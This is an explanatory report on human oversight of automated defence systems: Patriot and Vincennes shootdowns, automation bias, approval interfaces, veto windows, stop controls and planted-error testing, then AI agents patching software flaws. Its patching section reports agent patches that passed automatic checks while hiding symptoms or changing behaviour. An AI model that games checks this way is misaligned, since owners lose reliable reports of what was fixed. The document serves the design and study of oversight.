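Designing the interface starts with working out how much time the operator on watch has to judge a system's decision. A court can judge the decision years later with the help of a sealed log, but the operator has to judge it before the system acts, or soon enough afterwards to stop it.

### How long a person has to decide

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. The missile will arrive in 50 seconds. The system takes 5 seconds to confirm the track and an interceptor takes 15 seconds to reach the missile, so the crew have 30 seconds to decide. If ten missiles arrive together, the crew have 3 seconds for each. In general:

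time per decision = (distance ÷ speed − confirmation time − interceptor's flight time) ÷ number of tracks

A missile twice as fast would arrive in 25 seconds. If the other two times stayed the same, the crew would have 5 seconds, one-sixth of the time they had before.

A security team has more time for each decision but many more decisions to make. If a cyber defence agent asks for 1,000 approvals a day and each takes two minutes, the reviews take about 33 hours. Four analysts working eight-hour shifts could not finish them, even with no breaks or other work. A hospital with two analysts could give each request about 58 seconds.

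The two minutes are a guess, and real review times vary widely. In *Cry Wolf* (2020), 51 people each classified 50 alerts about suspicious logins with no time limit. The median participant took 15.6 minutes, or 19 seconds per alert. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), participants without the tool's guidance averaged 187 seconds per intrusion alert. At those speeds, 1,000 reviews would take from 5 to 52 hours, so an owner should time its own staff on its own alerts.

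Approving each action is real oversight if the person has time to check the proposal, has something to check it against besides the system's own conclusion, and can refuse it. An analyst who gets three requests a night to isolate a server, and can phone the technician, meets these conditions. An officer with 3 seconds per track has time to press a button but not to check anything, so the system is making the decision even if the record shows that a person approved it.

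### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Crews can also fail when they have enough time to handle all the tracks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded. The batteries also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense.

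The first was a British Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide rather than the ones Iraq was likely to have, and the descending Tornado met those criteria.

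Patriot shows its computers' conclusions to the crew as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The icon on this crew's screen meant that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide and little to check the icon against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

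The battery queried the Tornado's IFF system, which identifies friendly aircraft, and got no reply. The battery's equipment for the encrypted code was working, but nobody had loaded the unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The computer counted the lack of a reply as evidence that the aircraft was a hostile missile.

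If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and its officials blamed the misidentification on the transponder failure. The British inquiry named eight contributing factors, including the classification criteria, the training and the missing communications. The inquiry's account is more useful to a designer, because a battery will always encounter some aircraft with broken transponders.

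The second aircraft was a US Navy F-18. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, tells the story in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any engagement, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby.

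Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F-18 instead. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings, according to a 2004 news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

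An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and an example of hindsight bias. The interface certainly made an accidental launch easy, because the same command prepared the launchers and, in automatic mode, fired them. A safer interface would have shown the mode beside the command and required a separate confirmation of the message "Launchers will fire at track 12 when ready."

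The Defense Science Board also explains why an error rate that looked tiny was too high. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and about 60 Patriot units were deployed, so there could have been up to 2.5 million encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft. Two mistakes in 2.5 million encounters is less than one in a million. But the batteries had only nine enemy missiles to engage, so two of their 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft.

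The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also called for repairs to the encrypted IFF and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry also recommended a radio check of every aircraft's IFF after take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the IFF could fail.

### USS Vincennes in 1988

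More operator control helps only if operators read the system correctly. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner accurately, and the crew decided to fire. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony minute by minute.

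The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's fighters also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. An operator checking the airliner's IFF left the range setting on the airport, so the equipment probably picked up a military code from an aircraft on the ground. The operator announced a possible F-14 fighter, and someone attached that label to the track on the large screens.

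The airliner was climbing steadily, so the crew could have used its altitude to correct the mistake. But the large screens in front of the captain could not display altitude. It appeared as a number on smaller displays, where an operator had to compare successive readings to see a trend. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, one operator reported that the aircraft was descending. The air-defence officer passed this on without checking the display in front of him.

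The ship fired the first missile when the airliner was at 12,950 feet and still climbing. Several crew members remembered it being at about 7,800 feet around then. It had climbed past that altitude more than two minutes earlier and returned there only as it fell. The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

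The investigators suggested that stress had led the operator to fit the data to an attack he already expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, gives a more mechanical cause. The system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American jet that was descending far away. When the captain asked about the old number, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner.

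The tapes give Cox's account some support. They show an operator briefly selecting the old number, which then belonged to an aircraft flying at 448 knots. Crew members recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots for the airliner, which was flying at about 380. Either cause could produce a false report of descent, and an arrow beside the aircraft's symbol on the large screen could have exposed the error.

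Officials disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not settled the decision, while General Crist of Central Command thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe still recommended that the large screen show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The investigators also wanted the IFF range setting to follow the selected track automatically. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy would modify its displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

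A nearby frigate, USS Sides, had less advanced equipment, but its captain saw that the aircraft was climbing with none of an F-14's radar emissions and correctly judged it to be an airliner. According to Cox, he did not send this assessment to the Vincennes because he assumed that Aegis had a better picture.

### Why people miss the system's mistakes

The Patriot crew and the captain of the Sides both trusted a sophisticated system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains in its review of human studies that this bias leads to two kinds of error. People follow wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did when it shot down the Tornado, and they overlook problems that the system fails to flag.

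The ContextBuddy experiment tested whether highlighting the most relevant features of a security alert helps people judge it. When the detector had wrongly flagged harmless traffic, none of the participants working without guidance recognised the mistake, but 53.8% did with the highlighting. Overall accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%, and the average time fell from 187 to 142 seconds. These percentages are consistent with 13 people judging four alerts each, which would make the 53.8% seven people, so a larger trial could give quite different figures.

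Some products prevent people from catching threats that the system wrongly judges harmless. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes an email-security agent that closes every case it judges harmless, so analysts review only the suspicious ones. In the trial, which included planted errors, participants learned that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. At that rate, 1,000 closed cases would contain about 50 malicious emails that no analyst saw. Sending analysts a random sample of closed cases every day would at least let them estimate how many malicious emails the agent misses.

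Practitioners are becoming more worried about this kind of failure. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security operations centre staff, found that they ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater concern than the models' invented facts. Earlier research had mostly recorded complaints about false alarms. The study's findings are based on opinions rather than measurements, and it calls for experiments on analysts under time pressure.

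False alarms still do harm by causing alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from handling too many poor alerts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) lists causes found in earlier studies: large numbers of alerts, erratic quality and missing context. Fatigue can lead an analyst to dismiss a noisy detector's alerts even when they are right. In the same shift, the analyst may also show automation bias by approving everything from a reliable detector, including its mistakes.

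People also lose skills when the system does the work for them. According to an Army briefing after the invasion, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had atrophied. Hawley adds that the Army had reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War because the automatic mode seemed to work so well.

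Even a skilled crew finds it hard to stay vigilant. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that a system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, and that even good training may not make people reliable monitors. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable. A designer can change at least the last two.

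### What to put on the screen

The display should show what the system has not confirmed. For the Tornado, it could have read: "Possible anti-radiation missile. No reply to encrypted IFF. Unencrypted IFF not checked. Matches a generic profile, not a known Iraqi missile." A crew with one minute to decide could have read that and seen two reasons to wait.

A confidence figure is useful only if the operator knows how often the system is right at that figure. In the phishing trial, participants were told that about 80% of the system's "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were correct. But there is little evidence about which displays improve security analysts' decisions. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* found few empirical studies of how displays affect whether analysts escalate an alert, particularly when one kind of mistake does more harm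 than the other.

More information can also make things worse. In the ContextBuddy experiment, participants who could see both the full set of features and the short list were no more accurate than without guidance. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations can also increase over-reliance, but according to *Trusting the Tool*, they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. "A remote-administration tool is running; the on-call technician is on extension 4410" meets that condition because one phone call can verify it.

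Another technique is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the system's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. It takes time, so it suits an analyst with two minutes better than a missile crew with three seconds. A team could use it only for servers, or for one request in ten, to keep analysts in practice.

Grouping related requests saves time without taking the decision away from people. If 1,000 daily requests belong to 80 incidents and each incident takes ten minutes to review, the work falls from 33 hours to about 13. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa (2026) treat such correlation as one of four stages in handling alerts. But one wrong approval can then affect a dozen machines, so the screen should list every machine in the group and separate any that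 differs from the rest, such as a laboratory server among eleven laptops.

### When nobody can approve each action

When a system must act too quickly for people to approve each decision, they have to approve its design and limits in advance and review the records afterwards. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* gives the example of an electrical substation that a system may need to isolate within milliseconds to prevent cascading failures. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report on military AI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a weapon enters service.

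The Tornado case supports that argument, because the most important decision was probably the choice of classification criteria, and the people who made it had far longer than a minute. Narrower criteria based on Iraq's known weapons, or a rule against automatically classifying anything inside a return corridor as hostile, would have helped even a tired and isolated crew. But limits can also be wrong, and a wrong limit causes the same error at every battery that uses it.

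A veto window is a compromise in which the system announces an action and carries it out after a delay unless someone objects. The delay has to give that person time to notice the message, understand it and press the button. If those steps take an analyst 10, 25 and 5 seconds, a 30-second window is too short to object in, while a 60-second one may be useful. The window also has to be short enough for the defence to work, so there may be no length that meets both requirements.

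A veto can give operators little control. Patriot's automatic mode was a veto system, and Hawley found that it gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. The designer also has to decide what the system does when no operator responds. It could reasonably go ahead with isolating a laptop, but it should wait for as long as the threat allows before isolating a hospital server or firing on anything that might be an airliner.

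Operators also need a stop control that leaves the system in a known state. Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt agents immediately. Besides ending the AI process, they may have to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the underlying model. For the hospital's agent, the stopped state could keep existing blocks in place, prevent new actions, and send every alert to the on-call analyst. The owner should rehearse the stop, because an analyst who suddenly receives 1,000 alerts may not be able to handle them.

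After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight, though by luck no more missiles came.

A more flexible design changes the degree of autonomy with the workload. If a crew has 30 seconds and needs 10 to check each track, it can check three. With four or more tracks, the system has to make some decisions itself, and it should make the ones it handles most reliably. Hawley's early studies found Patriot's automatic mode unsuitable against conventional aircraft, but he accepts that a large ballistic missile attack could overwhelm people who approve each shot.

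A system could therefore engage ballistic missiles automatically during such an attack and leave anything that might be an aircraft to the crew. That division alone would not have been enough in the F-18 case, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile. Requiring a second radar to confirm each track would guard against interference at a single radar. Every screen should also show the current mode, since the tactical director either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode.

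Changing modes is risky because operators who have been watching passively take longer to detect a problem and respond. As with the alert levels in a permissions table, a person should make the change if there is time. If there isn't, the system should switch automatically when the number of tracks reaches a limit the crew approved beforehand. None of the Patriot or Vincennes sources reports an experiment showing that such a scheme reduces mistakes, so a buyer should ask for a trial with its own crews.

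### Testing with planted errors

Operators who never see the system make a mistake have little reason to look for one. Hawley recommends training with "tough cases" instead of rote drills. He says that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in Patriot software tests, particularly when events departed from the script. The Vincennes investigators suggested that some drones in live missile exercises imitate airliners and fly close to simulated enemies.

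A security team can plant errors during ordinary shifts to give analysts practice at catching them. The interface occasionally shows a fake request, such as one to isolate a healthy machine, that looks like any other. If the analyst approves it, the interface blocks the action and immediately shows them what they missed. If the real agent makes one serious mistake a year, planting one every week gives analysts about 50 times as much practice. Supervisors should avoid planting so many that analysts start refusing good requests.

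The same method can test an interface before an owner buys it, and the phishing trial is a good model. Its 167 security analysts each worked through a queue of 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts, including wrong verdicts of both kinds that the researchers had planted. A second group saw the emails in the same order without verdicts, and a third saw them in random order, also without verdicts. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of seeing the verdicts, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the order.

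For an autonomous system, the test also needs a deadline. Suppose an agent isolates office workstations after a 60-second veto window, and a hospital tests its analysts with 60 wrong proposals on a quiet shift and 60 on a busy one. These results are invented:

| | Quiet shift | Busy shift |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals per analyst per hour | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong proposals stopped in time | 48 of 60 | 27 of 60 |
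| Wrong proposals stopped too late | 6 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Wrong proposals never stopped | 6 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Right proposals stopped by mistake | 3% | 8% |

The catch rate is 80% on the quiet shift and 45% on the busy one. A test without the deadline would have given 90% and 65%, which is far too high. With 60 trials, the true busy-shift rate could be anywhere from about 33% to 58%, and the range is wider if a few analysts account for most of the misses.

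The assessor should test analysts under realistic conditions, on the night shift with the usual number of screens and no warning about which requests are false. The last row matters too, because an analyst who vetoed everything would catch every error. A requirement might therefore be that, at the busiest hour of a normal month, analysts stop at least 80% of wrong proposals in time and no more than 5% of right ones. If they fail, the owner can lengthen the window, reduce the number of requests or narrow what the agent may do, since telling analysts to pay more attention is unlikely to be enough.

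### The dispute over human approval in 2026

The NCSC's interim guidance of August 2026 recommends keeping human oversight for higher-risk uses of AI agents. Turner reports that the NCSC also wants real-time monitoring and suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are watching, then moving to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

The same month, TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reported the opposite emphasis at the Black Hat security conference. Experts there argued that companies will soon deploy thousands of agents, so security can't depend on a person approving what each one does. Even if 2,000 agents each made only one request a day, reviewing the requests for two minutes each would take about 67 hours of work a day.

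Requiring approval for everything can also let more attacks through. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which analysts recognise 90% of the real attacks they review. With minimal review, the organisation acts on 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of harmless events. When analysts review every alert, it acts on 0.7% of harmless events but only 88.5% of attacks, because the analysts sometimes dismiss an attack that the system had found.

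The model's assumption of 90% is plausible. *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates from operational data that experienced analysts under time pressure find 85 to 90% of attacks. The AI agent it tested found 97.1% of attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of harmless cases, within the analysts' usual range of 70 to 80%. The comparison is rough because the agent and the analysts worked on different cases, but it suggests that a rushed human check can make a good agent worse at finding attacks.

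Practitioners don't all agree with the experts at Black Hat. Most participants in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* insisted on keeping a person in the loop, and only a minority would trust language models to decide alone. Many were willing to adopt the models despite their concerns, partly because of competition. In a report on military use, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) writes that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions.

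People can oversee a system without approving every action, and much of the dispute comes from treating the two as the same. The NCSC's guidance also recognises arrangements in which people watch and can intervene. The volume of requests is a reason not to require approval for everything, but people can still approve the few actions that could do serious harm. If 1% of those 2,000 daily requests concern servers or patient equipment, reviewing them takes 40 minutes.

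Human oversight is hardest when an action is both dangerous and urgent, such as isolating a substation or firing during a mass missile attack. Neither cyber defence nor missile defence has a way to give a person real control at that moment. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* describes a sensible compromise in electricity grids, where automatic defences may block network traffic but typically can't operate physical switches without human authorisation. Missile defence has no such milder action, so the limits set beforehand and the decision to switch on automatic mode matter much more.

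For everything else, an owner can use its own records to decide whether to keep human approval. If analysts approved 4,998 of 5,000 workstation requests last year and missed half the planted errors, the approval step is mostly a formality. The owner should replace it with tighter limits and random checks, and have analysts spend the 167 hours it took on the kinds of requests they sometimes refuse.

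## Letting the system act before an attack

In proactive operation, a system acts without any sign that an attack is under way. If an agent repairs a flaw before an attacker can use it, an analyst might not later have to decide within a minute whether to isolate a server because the attacker may already be inside. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a notice from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) about joint work with the NCSC, lists hardening systems as one of three ways AI can help defenders, along with detecting and investigating threats and automating the response.

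Nearly all the evidence comes from cyber defence. In air defence, acting early would mean destroying a launcher or an aircraft that has not yet attacked. That decision belongs to commanders and governments and is far outside the role of a system like Phalanx.

### Forms of early action

| Form | What the agent does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for intruders | Reads logs and files for signs of an attacker that no alert has revealed | It exposes private data or slows machines down |
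| Finding and patching flaws | Tests the organisation's software for weaknesses and repairs them | A patch breaks a program that people need |
| Moving-target defence | Keeps changing addresses and other network settings, so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date | A device that relies on an old address loses its connection |
| Planting decoys | Adds fake machines, files or passwords, and raises an alarm when someone uses one | Staff mistake a decoy for the real thing |
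| Acting outside the network | Breaks into the attacker's server to shut it down or delete stolen data | The server belongs to another victim |

The forms are ordered roughly from least to most intrusive, but how intrusive an action is can depend more on its details than on its category. A decoy computer at an unused address disturbs almost nobody, while a fake patient record in a live database could mislead a doctor.

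An organisation's legal authority usually ends with the systems it owns or has permission to test. In most countries it is a crime to enter someone else's computer without permission, and a defensive motive is generally no excuse. Attackers often work through machines they have taken over, so an agent that strikes back might shut down the systems of an uninvolved victim, such as a dental clinic.

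Some equipment in the hospital's own building may be off limits to the agent. For example, the hospital may lease a scanner whose maker forbids changes to the software. Even looking for flaws can require permission. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may examine, but covers closed-source software only where Anthropic has authorisation. The hospital should list the addresses that the agent may probe or change, and set its network equipment to block the agent's traffic to all others. An assessor can then check the block by trying to make the agent scan a test machine that is not on the list.

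### Justifying an action when nothing has happened

The earlier rule, to act alone when p > C / (C + L), still applies, but p is now the probability that someone will exploit the flaw before staff would have fixed it. That probability is usually small. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

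If p is 2 in 442, acting alone does less harm on average only when L is more than 220 times C. Suppose one patch in 50 causes an outage that wastes 500 hours of work. C is then 10 hours on average, so L would have to be more than 2,200 hours. The true probability for one hospital could be lower, since VulnCheck counts exploitation anywhere in the world, but it could also be much higher for a server that anyone on the internet can reach.

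A system searching for hidden intruders has no alert to narrow its search, so it faces the same base-rate problem that produced 187 false alarms for every real one in the C-MADF example.

The owner also sees the harm from early action more easily than the benefits. If nobody attacks a patched server, the owner can't tell whether the patch deterred anyone, but people complain immediately if the patch breaks the server. An assessor can show some of the benefits by having outside testers attack two copies of the network, one with the agent's changes and one without, and comparing how long they take to reach the laboratory server.

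The argument for acting early anyway is that people can't fix flaws as fast as they are found. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser with Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. The same source puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, and users then have to install the patch. The Record reports that the NCSC has warned of a "patch wave", in which new flaws emerge faster than most organisations can fix them.

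The evidence that attackers are exploiting flaws at the same pace is weaker. As of July 2026, the NCSC had not seen an attack on real systems run autonomously from start to finish, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026). The NCSC expects AI-assisted attackers to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. An owner who waits to see whether that forecast is right will have little time left to build a patching process, so it makes sense to build one now and give it authority gradually.

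### How automatic patching works

Automatic patching is the most thoroughly measured form of early action. Suppose the hospital's laboratory program reserves 64 characters for each patient's name but never checks the name's length. A longer name overwrites whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker could use this to take control of the server.

The agent first has to reproduce the flaw by finding an input that triggers it, which competitors in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge called a proof of vulnerability. It can use fuzzing, which feeds the program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes, or have a language model read the code and work out an input that should trigger the flaw. In this example, a message with a 200-character name would trigger it. One run may not be enough. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the DARPA competition by a different group from the one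 behind C-MADF, describes a program that crashed only on its second run, so systems that ran each input once discarded valid proofs.

Next the agent writes a patch, but it should look for the root cause first, because the program may crash in code far from the mistake. For example, the laboratory program might crash while printing a report even though the error is in the code that reads incoming messages.

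The agent then rebuilds the program and tries the 200-character name again. It should also try other inputs, such as a long address, and fuzz the patched program. If anything still triggers the flaw, the agent revises the patch. Next, it runs regression tests to check that everything that worked before still works.

The owner should release the patch first to a test copy, then to a few machines, then to the rest. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, which crashed millions of Windows computers, shows the danger of updating everyone at once. The early stages have to be large enough to reveal uncommon faults. If a patch breaks one machine in 100, a trial on 20 machines has only an 18% chance of revealing the problem, while a trial on 300 has a 95% chance. A hospital with a single laboratory server can't release the patch in stages, so it needs a realistic copy to test on.

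The agent also needs a way to undo a patch, which means keeping the old version of the program and a backup of the data. Undoing the patch reopens the flaw, so the agent should have a temporary measure ready, such as blocking messages with long names. Staff should rehearse undoing the patch, because if it changes how the program stores results, the old version may not be able to read them.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

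The final of the AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, tested every step up to the regression tests. Seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they found 54 and patched 43, or 68% of the total. DARPA first gave the total as 70 and later corrected it. Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. The counts combine all seven systems, so a buyer of any one should expect fewer flaws found and patched.

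The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these and 11 patches. Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 flaws, 12 of which had patches.

DARPA's widely quoted cost of $152 per task covers more than patches. The *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that successful tasks also included proofs of vulnerability, verdicts on bug reports, and bundles linking such items. The teams spent a total of $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. The $8,300 figure overstates what one system would cost, because several teams patched the same flaws and some of the money was spent on finding them.

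To earn points, a patch had to build, stop the flaw from triggering and pass tests of the program's functions. The organisers tested each patch against every relevant proof of vulnerability from all seven teams, as well as their own. This is worth copying for buyers, because a patch that blocks only the input its author had in mind will often fail against an input from someone else.

The scoring was lenient about errors. The organisers multiplied each challenge score by

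1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of accurate submissions. A team that was wrong half the time therefore lost only about 6% of its score. Patches that failed the functional tests didn't count against accuracy at all. DARPA wanted to encourage experiments, but a hospital would lose far more than 6% from an agent whose patches were wrong half the time.

Patch accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%. The two lowest scores, 23% and 32%, came mostly from bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. Redundant patches also counted as inaccurate under the rules. The team with 100% fuzzed its patched programs for five minutes and filtered its patches strictly, though it may also have worked on easier flaws.

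Reliability mattered as much as skill. Team Atlanta's winning system gained most of its lead after the second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through. Zhang, Park and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three. An owner should therefore have the agent send a regular signal that it is still running, and test what happens when the signal stops.

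### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Zhang, Park and colleagues also gave two simpler patching agents the same 63 flaws, along with a working proof of vulnerability for each flaw. Two reviewers then read every patch that had passed the automatic checks.

| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | 53 | 57 |
| Flaws with a patch that the reviewers accepted | 33 | 31 |
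| Share of apparent fixes that were wrong | 38% | 46% |

Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, so current models probably do better. The mistakes are still worth testing for:

- Some patches hid the symptom. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, an agent might cap the number of repetitions without correcting the error that caused the loop.
- Others were incomplete, such as one that tightened the settings of a program that reads XML files but missed a critical one.
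- Some changed what the program did. One left an image with the wrong colours along its edges, and another rewrote links inside an archive when it should only have checked them.
- A few added new bugs, including a memory leak.

If 38% of test-passing patches were wrong, an agent that installed 50 a year on its own would install about 19 bad ones. An incomplete patch may leave the server no weaker than before, but the flaw is then recorded as fixed, so nobody looks at it again. A patch that changes the software's results could do more harm than the flaw.

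The hospital can catch many changes in behaviour by running a month of real laboratory messages through the old and new versions and comparing the output. Any difference on a normal message needs an explanation. The comparison won't show whether the patch fixes the root cause, so a programmer who didn't see the agent's reasoning should try to trigger the flaw in other ways. For important servers, someone should also read the patch. Reading is the most expensive step. The two agents used $341 of model time, while the reviewers needed two person-weeks.

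The finalists have kept working on real software since the final, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Andrew Carney, who ran the competition for DARPA, thinks automatic patch validation would be very valuable to infrastructure operators, who struggle to test patches on their customised equipment. The reviewers' results suggest that validation can weed out bad patches, though passing it doesn't yet prove that a patch is good. Operators have also been slow to sign up, and Theori, the third-placed team, had agreements with fewer than five.

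### Why fixing lags behind finding

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to its strongest models for finding flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source software and lists its findings in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who counted 5,276 flaws after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries. Anthropic had marked 217 of these as fixed, or about 4%, and had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. The remaining 193 were awaiting disclosure.

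On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure of 629 patched flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report, and that only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs. An earlier reading of the dashboard, which Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted in May, makes it possible to see the trend:

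| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers are fixing a larger share than before, yet the backlog has tripled. Even a released patch protects nobody until users install it.

People are the bottleneck at several points. Anthropic pays outside firms to check findings before it reports them. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and judged 94% of those reviewed to be real flaws. Anthropic now also sends unreviewed findings to maintainers who ask for them, so the maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports. Poireault writes that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that Stenberg confirmed six as low severity.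 Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

Organisations can move faster on code they control. Anthropic says that companies using another of its models patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, though it does not report how many patches were correct. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month-long pilot in which nine public bodies used AI to search their own published code. They found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in model fees, about £32 each. They fixed all the critical ones, but the case study warns that "finding isn't the same as fixing". One team had a person check every line before escalating a finding.

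A hospital mostly runs other people's software, so its position is closer to that of a curl user than to that of the nine public bodies. If its agent finds 40 possible flaws a week and staff can deal with 10, more than 1,500 will be waiting after a year. An intruder who obtained the list could also use it to plan an attack. The hospital should slow the search to match the pace of repairs and judge the agent by the time from finding a flaw to installing a fix. If it wants to publish the list, it can show only a fingerprint of each flaw until disclosure, as Anthropic's ledger does.

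### Britain's Cyber Shield

Cyber Shield, with its paired red and blue agents, would attempt early action on a national scale. The NCSC and Britain's technology ministry set out the plan on 7 July 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists six capabilities that it needs:

- AI that is reliable and explainable enough for live systems;
- agents that answer to separate organisations but can communicate securely;
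- automatic discovery and repair of flaws;
- real-time sharing of information, so that organisations can detect and contain the same intruder;
- national scanning of important internet addresses for exposed flaws;
- rapid national countermeasures, such as blocking known malicious domains.

The rest depend on the first, which needs a pass mark. For the repair agents, independent reviewers might have to accept at least 95% of the patches that pass all automatic checks. Neither agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to 95%.

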